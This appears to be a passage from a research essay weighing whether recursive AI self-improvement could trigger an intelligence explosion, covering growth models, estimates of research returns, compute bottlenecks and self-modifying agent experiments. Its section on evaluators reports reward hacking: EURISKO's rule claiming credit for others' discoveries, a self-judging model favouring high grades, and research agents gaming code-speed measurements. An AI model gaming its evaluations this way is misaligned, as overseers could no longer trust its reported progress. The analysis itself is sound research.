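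For AI, the most important assumptions concern what research needs. The basic model treats computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, but real laboratories also use it for experiments and training new models. Tadepalli's model has the same gap, as he acknowledges. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power and training data as possible constraints on progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds bottlenecks from people, computing power and data, and a second loop in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. That loop could remove the computing bottleneck, but only as quickly as companies can build and install the chips.

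The basic model also assumes that λ and β stay constant while efficiency rises a thousandfold or a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on software improvements and an initial speedup from AI that automates research. This lets them calculate how far and how quickly an explosion might go, but they call their model "extremely basic" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their caution is justified, because small changes in λ greatly change the results. With β at 0.5, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the growth exponent from 0.9 to 1.1, and the time for a millionfold gain in the table falls from 30 years to 7.5. Modellers can't get the right values from the equations, so they have to estimate λ and β from the history of research, almost all of it done by people.

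## What the record of past research says about returns

In the standard growth equation, self-improvement accelerates only if the returns to research effort, λ/β, exceed 1. Economists estimate these returns by comparing how quickly a technology improved with how quickly the research devoted to it grew. If research effort doubled once while the technology's performance doubled twice, the returns were roughly 2.

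### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists measured research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research brings. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, a result the philosopher David Thorstad cites in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The doublings continued only because the industry was putting about eighteen times as much research into them by 2014.

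Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined Bloom's data for the whole US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) grew 1.41% a year, while research effort grew 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second puts λ/β at about 0.27, far too low for acceleration.

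The same calculation gives a very different result for Moore's law. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count, so the most famous example of falling research productivity has returns of about 5.

Falling productivity means only that a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. If research effort had doubled every time the number of transistors did, it would have grown about two-millionfold by 2014 instead of eighteenfold, and chips would have improved much faster than they did. That never happened because more transistors don't create more chip researchers. But growth models assume that better AI software does create more AI researchers, in which case progress can accelerate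 even though each researcher achieves less.

The economy-wide figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Bloom and his colleagues estimated research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated men. This measure rose almost in step with productivity (a correlation of 0.974). Erdil and colleagues calculate that, as a result, 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. That is hard to believe, but anyone who accepts the estimate of 0.27 needs some other reason to think this measure of research drove the growth.

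### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", by which he means that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. He gives five reasons:

1. Such long and rapid growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
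2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck, such as the time needed to build a factory, is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Physical limits are close in some areas. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

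It is fair to demand strong evidence for foom. A software explosion that raised AI's research ability tenfold in two years would be much less extraordinary, and most of Thorstad's argument doesn't address it.

Thorstad anticipates the objection that ideas might not get harder to find for AI researchers. He replies that research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, whoever is fishing. This is a good answer to the view that AI will reduce β to zero. Thorstad adds that even a slow decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement. In the growth models, however, the number of AI researchers compounds too.

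Thorstad also criticises the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom gave for rapid growth. Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the first years of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available.

Bostrom supposed that a system might double in capacity every 18 months under constant research effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances. If the system's own contribution to the research grows with its capacity, the growth exponent is 2. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law wasn't constant, but rose eighteen-fold. He is right, but the correction matters less than he suggests, because with λ at 1 and transistor counts doubling every two years, it lowers the exponent only from 2 to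 about 1.8.

Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his fifth reason. If intelligence doubled fewer than about four times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, returns were below 1, however many transistors there were. He notes that if intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which does sound absurd. But linear gains on one scale can be exponential on another, as with chess ratings, so his examples don't show how much AI's research ability has grown. In the standard model, AI also doesn't have to become more intelligent, only more efficient, provided that extra researchers of the same ability speed up progress.

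### Estimates for software

A software explosion depends on the returns to software research, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for five fields. Their best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers publish its playing strength and the number of tests they run. The researchers converted Stockfish's gains in strength between 2013 and 2024 into software efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it needed to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

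They then estimated λ and β from 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps. The best fit was a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so λ/β is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Dividing the growth rates, as in the calculation for Moore's law, would have given 2.4. That method is reliable only when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

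For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average doubling time for efficiency over the whole period. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Reinforcement learning trains a program through trial and reward, and it counts as more efficient here when the program needs less experience. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as a limited budget.

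| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Middle estimate of λ/β | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but three of the intervals also include values below 1. The intervals are wide because each comes from a single observation. Before looking at the data, Erdil and colleagues gave λ/β a 90% chance of lying between about 0.03 and 37. One doubling time narrows this range a lot, but not enough to show reliably whether λ/β is above or below 1. It also can't show whether Jones's equation fits the field.

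The interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, but I wouldn't rely on it.

The number of authors grew about 7 or 8% a year for both SAT solvers and linear programming, so most of the difference between their returns comes from the doubling times. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is based on a statement that algorithms had improved at least as much as hardware, and on the usual pace of Moore's law.

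The results also depend on whom we count as a researcher. For chess, we could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. A narrow group often starts small and grows quickly, which makes the returns look lower. Counting only researchers makes the returns look higher if their computing power for experiments also grew, because some of the progress credited to them came from the extra computing.

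According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, the historical estimates by Erdil's group and by Eth and Davidson both imply that software progress would not sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI. Any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort, and whether AI could cause it depends on whether extra researchers are useful without extra chips.

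### When research needs computing power

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research uses labour, L, and computing power, K, with equal weights, a standard formula for research output is:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and computing power stays there. With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 2/(1 + 1/L), so output stays below 2 however much labour we add. With σ at 2, it becomes (½ + ½√L)², and a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about thirtyfold. With σ at exactly 1, output is the square root of L.

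| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation and worked out when software progress would become explosive on a fixed stock of chips:

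- If σ is above 1, λ/β has to be above 1, as in the basic model.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ/β multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With equal weights, λ/β has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Even if σ is below 1, the limit on research output may be far away. At σ = 0.9, output could in theory rise 512-fold before a shortage of computing power stopped its growth, though ten thousand times as much labour would raise it only 32-fold. An AI could therefore speed up research a good deal without meeting the conditions for an explosion.

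The same mathematics applies to work that only people can do. If AI does 90% of research tasks with unlimited computing power, an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks raises the limit in Tadepalli's model from ten times to a hundred times what people could produce alone.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to changing prices. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more computing per employee. If a 10% rise in relative wages leads to about 20% more computing per employee, σ is about 2. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace computing power.

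They then measured computing power by how many experiments close to the size of the leading models it could run. If the newest model takes ten times as much computing to train as the last one, an experiment at that size also needs ten times as much, so a laboratory with ten times as many chips can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

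Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. By their conditions, that small change would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find.

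If computing power itself were the right measure, σ shouldn't change much when the calculation includes the size of training runs. It changes completely, which counts against the first estimate. But the second estimate relies more heavily on the doubtful ratio, so we can't simply prefer it.

To decide between them, we would need to know how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this kind raises output but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing the bottleneck directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead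 of people. An even cheaper option would be for laboratories to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Gains that depended on scale

Computing power may also determine how useful a new algorithm is. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to train a model of the same quality. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the gains were much larger for large models than for small ones. One example is the change from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Another is a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more training text.

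Cunningham and colleagues report from this work that algorithms for the initial training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 9,500-fold and 58-fold, respectively. A forecast that uses the higher rate for a world with no growth in computing power could therefore be far too optimistic.

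*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this as a change in the exponent of the scaling law, the equation that relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Suppose a new algorithm gets the same performance from *C* units of computing as the old one got from *C*^1.1 units. Switching to it has the same effect as multiplying the computing by 100 for a run of 10²⁰ units and by 316 for a run of 10²⁵, so a laboratory with enough chips for the larger run gains about three times as much from the same discovery.

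Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, better algorithms raise capability until efficiency also reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing unless training compute also increases. An AI with a fixed stock of chips could therefore make many discoveries and still not become much more capable.

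Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could make it harder to discover better algorithms and to benefit from them. But past progress may have depended on scale partly because laboratories expected to have more chips each year and looked for methods that would use them well. An AI limited to its existing chips would have reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. We can't learn from the historical record how many such methods there are, because the best-funded researchers had little reason to search for them.

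### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these separate pieces of evidence in one calculation. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1:

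1. The return to research effort, λ/β. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so they set this at 1.
2. The response of capability to better algorithms. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimate a response of 6.5. A doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points.
3. The response of research effort to capability, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

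They therefore calculated that the third quantity would have to be about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), meaning that each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort, which doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

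To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then add only about 47% to research effort, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself.

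The engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and people's labour is only one part of research, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But the threshold of 15% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold when every stage of development is counted. With their other values unchanged, this lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 1.5-fold growth that Gundlach's group found at small scale raises the threshold to about 40%. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends on which measure of past progress we use.

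The paper also describes a way to estimate the third quantity without asking engineers. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a measure of how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates of that measure range from about 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the share would have to be more than half to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even a share of 100% would be too low. Laboratories haven't published the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments. This method therefore suggests weaker feedback than the survey does, though the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date.

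Several feedback loops can sustain an acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues use a general 2026 result by Tom Davidson and others to show this. Suppose a 1% improvement in methods for training AI speeds up further work on training by 0.7% and work on running AI cheaply by 0.4%. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in running AI speeds up further work on running it by 0.7% and work on training by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, but if both improve by 1%, each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough.

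An acceleration can also end early because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps that use equal computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one but can't improve the other, total efficiency only roughly doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check results, so progress could speed up sharply for a while and then slow down again. They call such episodes "growth spurts".

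They also think feedback has become stronger, because recent gains in capability seem to have helped research much more than earlier ones. The average of 9% could hide such a change. If the first eight of the 16 points made engineers only 1.2 times as fast and the other eight brought the rest of the fourfold speedup, the recent figure would be about 16% a point, right at the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they are least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress.

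## Experiments with programs that modify themselves

Researchers have built programs that change their own code or weights. These test the argument more directly than most of the historical record, which concerns people improving things other than themselves. Suppose an agent rewrites its own code and then solves 60% of a set of programming tasks instead of 40%. This shows that self-improvement is possible, but skeptics mainly doubt that intelligence is an efficient tool for improving intelligence. To refute them, the new version also has to be better than the old one at making the next improvement. Otherwise the gains come from a search procedure that doesn't improve, and they stop once that procedure has found what it can.

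What we can learn from an experiment depends on which parts of the program could change, which stayed fixed, who judged the changes, and whether later gains built on earlier ones.

### The rule that took credit

In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb. It could write new rules, change old ones and rate how useful each had been, and it could apply this process to itself. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview on a Chinese news site, reports that EURISKO won the 1981 national championship of Traveller TCS, a war game with fleets of spaceships, and won again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles and changed its approach after defeats.

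The program's internal ratings were less reliable. One rule rose almost to the top without discovering anything important. When other rules made a discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the program rated it as if it had made the discovery.

The victories show that EURISKO found good fleet designs, but the tournament didn't measure whether each useful rule made the next one easier to find, and the ratings couldn't measure this reliably.

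### The first systems built on language models

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests where the original Gödel machine required proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own harness while the language model inside stays the same. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent edits its own code to produce a new version.
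3. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and its results influence which agents the system picks later.

The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) adds that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that the SWE-bench result comes from a subset of the test. The gains accumulated because successful versions became the starting point for others. The changes included better editing tools and better ways of handling long texts.

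Arguably, this already meets the criterion. *Hyperagents* (2026) argues that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible, but it assumes that programming tests measure the right kind of coding. The tests mostly involve fixing a known problem, whereas self-improvement also requires working out what is worth changing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people generated the instructions for each change. *Hyperagents* describes a version in which the agent can edit that procedure too.

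Test scores also did not reliably predict which agents would have the best descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, therefore judges an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. This comes closer to measuring an agent's ability to improve, though a descendant's success may still come from the fixed model and the search procedure.

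SEAL, also from 2025, changes the model's weights instead of the harness. The model writes its own training data and then trains on it, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) explains. Its developers, Adam Zweiger and colleagues, judged the data by how well the model did on tasks after training. They found that the model forgot earlier material as updates accumulated, so its gains didn't simply add together.

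Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) came closest to improving a leading model. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that do best in automatic tests. People choose the program and write the tests. One change sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, and Google DeepMind reported that this cut the training time by about 1%. An AI had therefore helped to train its own successor faster. But halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of this size, and nothing in the result suggests that one saving makes the next easier to find.

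### Seven improvements in eight days

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve pieces of code, for example by training a more accurate model or finding a better method for a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's own code and its results, then proposes a rewrite of that code.

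The research agent could see only a public score while it worked. AIDE² accepted a rewrite of the agent only if its final solutions also scored higher on hidden data. Every version had the same budget for each task, so none could score higher by using more computing power. The language models stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash running the research agents and Claude Opus 4.7 running the agent that rewrote them.

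AIDE² ran without supervision for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

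This is good evidence that an automatic process can make useful, lasting improvements to a research agent. Many of these improvements changed how the agent used its budget. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread the full history of its attempts each time. The final version kept several strategies going and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. But an agent can't keep cutting its prompts fiftyfold, so a reduction like this is weak evidence of what later rounds would bring. The final version beat the one accepted at step 47 on two of the four outside benchmarks and did worse on the other two.

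The human-built production agent proposed all the rewrites throughout the eight days. The accepted versions were successive drafts of the code it was editing, and none of them took over the editing. Huxiu's second overview, *递归自我改进* (2026), wrongly describes each accepted version as carrying out the next round.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately in what they call the "ignition test". The version accepted at step 47 did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in three others. Each run spent 50 steps improving the same initial research agent. The average final score was 0.780 with the new rewriter and 0.782 with the human-built one. The new rewriter came near its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to mean much.

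The ignition test is the most relevant result so far, and it is inconclusive. The new agent was about as good at improving research agents as one that people had spent two years developing, which is impressive. But it wasn't measurably better at this than the agent that produced it, and self-improvement can't accelerate unless new agents are better at improving agents than their predecessors were.

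### Do later rounds bring smaller gains?

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to reduce the resources the process needs by leaving out the tests. In each generation, their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes to a coding agent's harness and builds a separate version for each. The language model then reads all seven and combines compatible ideas from them in one new agent. Automatic checks reject programs that don't run properly, but nobody measures how well the programs solve tasks until the end. The model and the improvement procedure stayed the same throughout.

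Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, giving all three the same starting agent and model. The two older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their changes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
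| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The older systems gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had used for selection and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Some of their gains carried over to a different language model, though Ren and colleagues ran each system only once. ELITE's gains were also smaller on new tasks, but it still improved on them.

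A run of ELITE took about five hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This suggests that self-improvement can be worth its cost, at least for a simple harness with obvious weaknesses.

The gains slowed after the first update. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added 5 points in total, and two of those updates made the agent worse. Some slowing is inevitable because a score can't exceed 100%, but progress also slowed when measured as the share of remaining failures eliminated. The first update eliminated 54% of failures, and the next four together eliminated 27% of those left.

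*The Trinity* (2026) found much the same with agents that work with images and other media as well as text. Their average score on benchmarks they hadn't trained on rose by 22 points over four rounds, with almost 16 of those points coming in the first. But large first gains may partly reflect a poor starting point. When ELITE started from an established coding agent with a stronger model, the first accepted update added less than 2 points, the next two added almost 7, and the following three added a little over 3.

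These results fit Ord's expectation that an agent would find some improvements to its harness and then run out. None of the experiments ran long enough to show where the limit is, and a better model might find improvements that these models missed.

### Changing how a model learns

An AI could get past the limits of its harness by designing better training methods, because every later model would benefit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with ten existing research projects, each using a different kind of training or a related method. An AI agent had four hours and one powerful chip to improve a project's algorithm. A fixed program then ran the agent's code from scratch, for up to 12 hours, and measured the result with a test the agent couldn't run.

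A score of 0.1 means the new algorithm was as good as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and more than two-fifths of them made the algorithm worse. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result.

This result is better than it sounds, because a perfect score is impossible on several tasks. One would require a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues also didn't have human researchers attempt the tasks, so we can't tell whether 0.250 is poor or excellent for four hours' work.

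Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 kept the learning method and changed settings such as the length of training or the size of each step. The other 122 changed the learning method and scored higher, averaging 0.226 compared with 0.126. Some of this difference may arise because stronger systems attempted such changes more often. When the agents had more time to reason, the share that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%.

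In one project, a model learned a game by trial and error. Because a program could calculate the best move in every position, several agents generated many positions and trained the model to copy the best moves. This raised its success rate from 17% to 100%. This method works only where a program can already find the right answer.

AI4AI-Bench measures one round of improvement to other models, most of them small. It doesn't test whether an agent built with one of the new algorithms would be better at designing the next one.

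### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint posted by Fan, He and colleagues on 16 November 2026, describes a more literal kind of self-modification. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers to mathematics problems. They blocked ordinary training, but the model could write short programs that changed the weights directly and could run itself up to 20 times to test the changes.

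In the main experiment, another program tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This edit increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then reached the length limit before the model finished.

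Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the model's accuracy "only rises". This is true of the best version so far, but each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. The three submitted edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. If nothing else carried over between sessions, the three results would be independent and would have a one in six chance of coming out in rising order.

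The model seems to have improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics. In an earlier session with a tighter limit on length, 96% of the answers it finished were correct, but it finished fewer than one in five. Some of its unfinished answers repeated a single sentence hundreds of times. The Rio Times reports a similar experiment at MIT, in which GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of much smaller models. Astra stopped one model from repeating itself endlessly but couldn't improve another that rarely repeated itself.

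Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model by overwriting part of one layer with random numbers, and the copy then solved no problems. The undamaged model found the faulty part and limited its extreme values, which restored accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The diagnosis is impressive, but the repair fixed a known kind of fault and didn't take the model beyond its original ability.

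Smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion model tried random changes but withdrew them after getting every problem wrong in its own tests. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that a system must be fairly capable before it can improve itself at all. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the largest model also withdrew its edit in the session that used the same length limit as the smaller models. It succeeded in sessions with shorter answers, which left time for more tests.

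The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November. Nobody has yet tested whether the edited model is better at editing weights, and replicating the result would not show this.

### Who judges the changes

All these systems need an evaluator, and a faulty one can make self-improvement look successful when it isn't. EURISKO's credit-taking rule is an early example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what its designers wanted.

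A subtler problem arises when a system judges its own work. In a training method called Meta-Rewarding, a language model answers questions, grades its answers and then judges its own grading. Huxiu reports that in this last role the model came to prefer high grades. If the grades keep rising while the answers don't improve, the system will record progress that hasn't happened.

Hidden tests help reduce reward hacking. In AIDE², the research agent never saw the scores that decided whether a rewrite was kept. Srikanth and colleagues then checked the agents for reward hacking on a new kind of task, speeding up small pieces of code. They compared the speedup each agent measured in isolation with the speedup when the code ran inside a real training program. The original agent gamed the measurement in 55% of cases, and the final version still did so in 32%.

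Even with a reliable test, a program that modifies itself improves only at what the test measures. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent that changed its harness to get better at factual questions raised its score on them from 82% to 88%, but its score on difficult science questions fell from 65% to 53%. Ren and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they modified ELITE to choose versions by their test results. In a single run, the modified ELITE scored 91.7% on the tasks used for selection, 6 points more than the ordinary ELITE, but did worse on both other benchmarks.

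The evaluator could also improve along with the agent. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes a coding agent and its reviewer together. An ordinary benchmark still tests the agent afterwards, which matters because the two could drift in the same direction.

Good evaluation takes a lot of computation. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much text language models processed when agents improved themselves while working through a series of tasks. They compared six methods, three of which tested proposed changes by having the agent redo earlier tasks. In these three, checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the text processed for self-improvement. That total excludes work on the tasks themselves, which required less text processing than self-improvement in every comparison.

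A much simpler method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the other three and used 66% to 71% less text on average. After every four tasks, the agent looked at its failures and revised a short page of notes, without testing whether the notes helped. Some differences in accuracy were tiny. On one series of 89 tasks, the agent with notes solved just one more task than Meta-Harness, a method that rewrites the harness.

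This is strong evidence that elaborate self-improvement can be inefficient, but the task series were short. To complete those 89 tasks, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens (fragments of text) than the notes required, but it used 578 million to improve itself. If it had kept saving tokens at that rate and further updates had used none, the savings would have offset those 578 million tokens after about 1,700 tasks. A company whose agents handle millions of tasks could easily save more than that.

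For a fast takeoff, time matters more than cost. If checking also took 75% to 94% of the time in each round, an AI that thought of changes instantly would shorten the round by only 6% to 25%. Faster AI could speed up much of the checking too, since that consists mainly of agents redoing tasks, but it couldn't speed up a test that requires a long training run.

Removing checks altogether doesn't work either. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's basic checks that a program worked, its score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 85.6% to 59.4%, slightly below where it had started. The AI researcher Zitong Yang said in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He argued that an agent that can't check whether its work is good may get stuck after the first round.

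### Measuring the ability to improve

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer-reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", improve how they produce later ones. They find no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey appeared in September, before the November experiments, but those experiments don't overturn its conclusion, because they measured gains in task performance, not in the ability to improve.

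An experiment could measure that ability directly by comparing an old improver with a new improver it had produced. Each would try to make the same further gain with two agents, the original and a later, better version, using the same language models, budget and hidden tests. Suppose the average times were as follows.

| | Improving the original agent | Improving the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 100 hours | 130 hours |
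| New improver | 80 hours | 104 hours |

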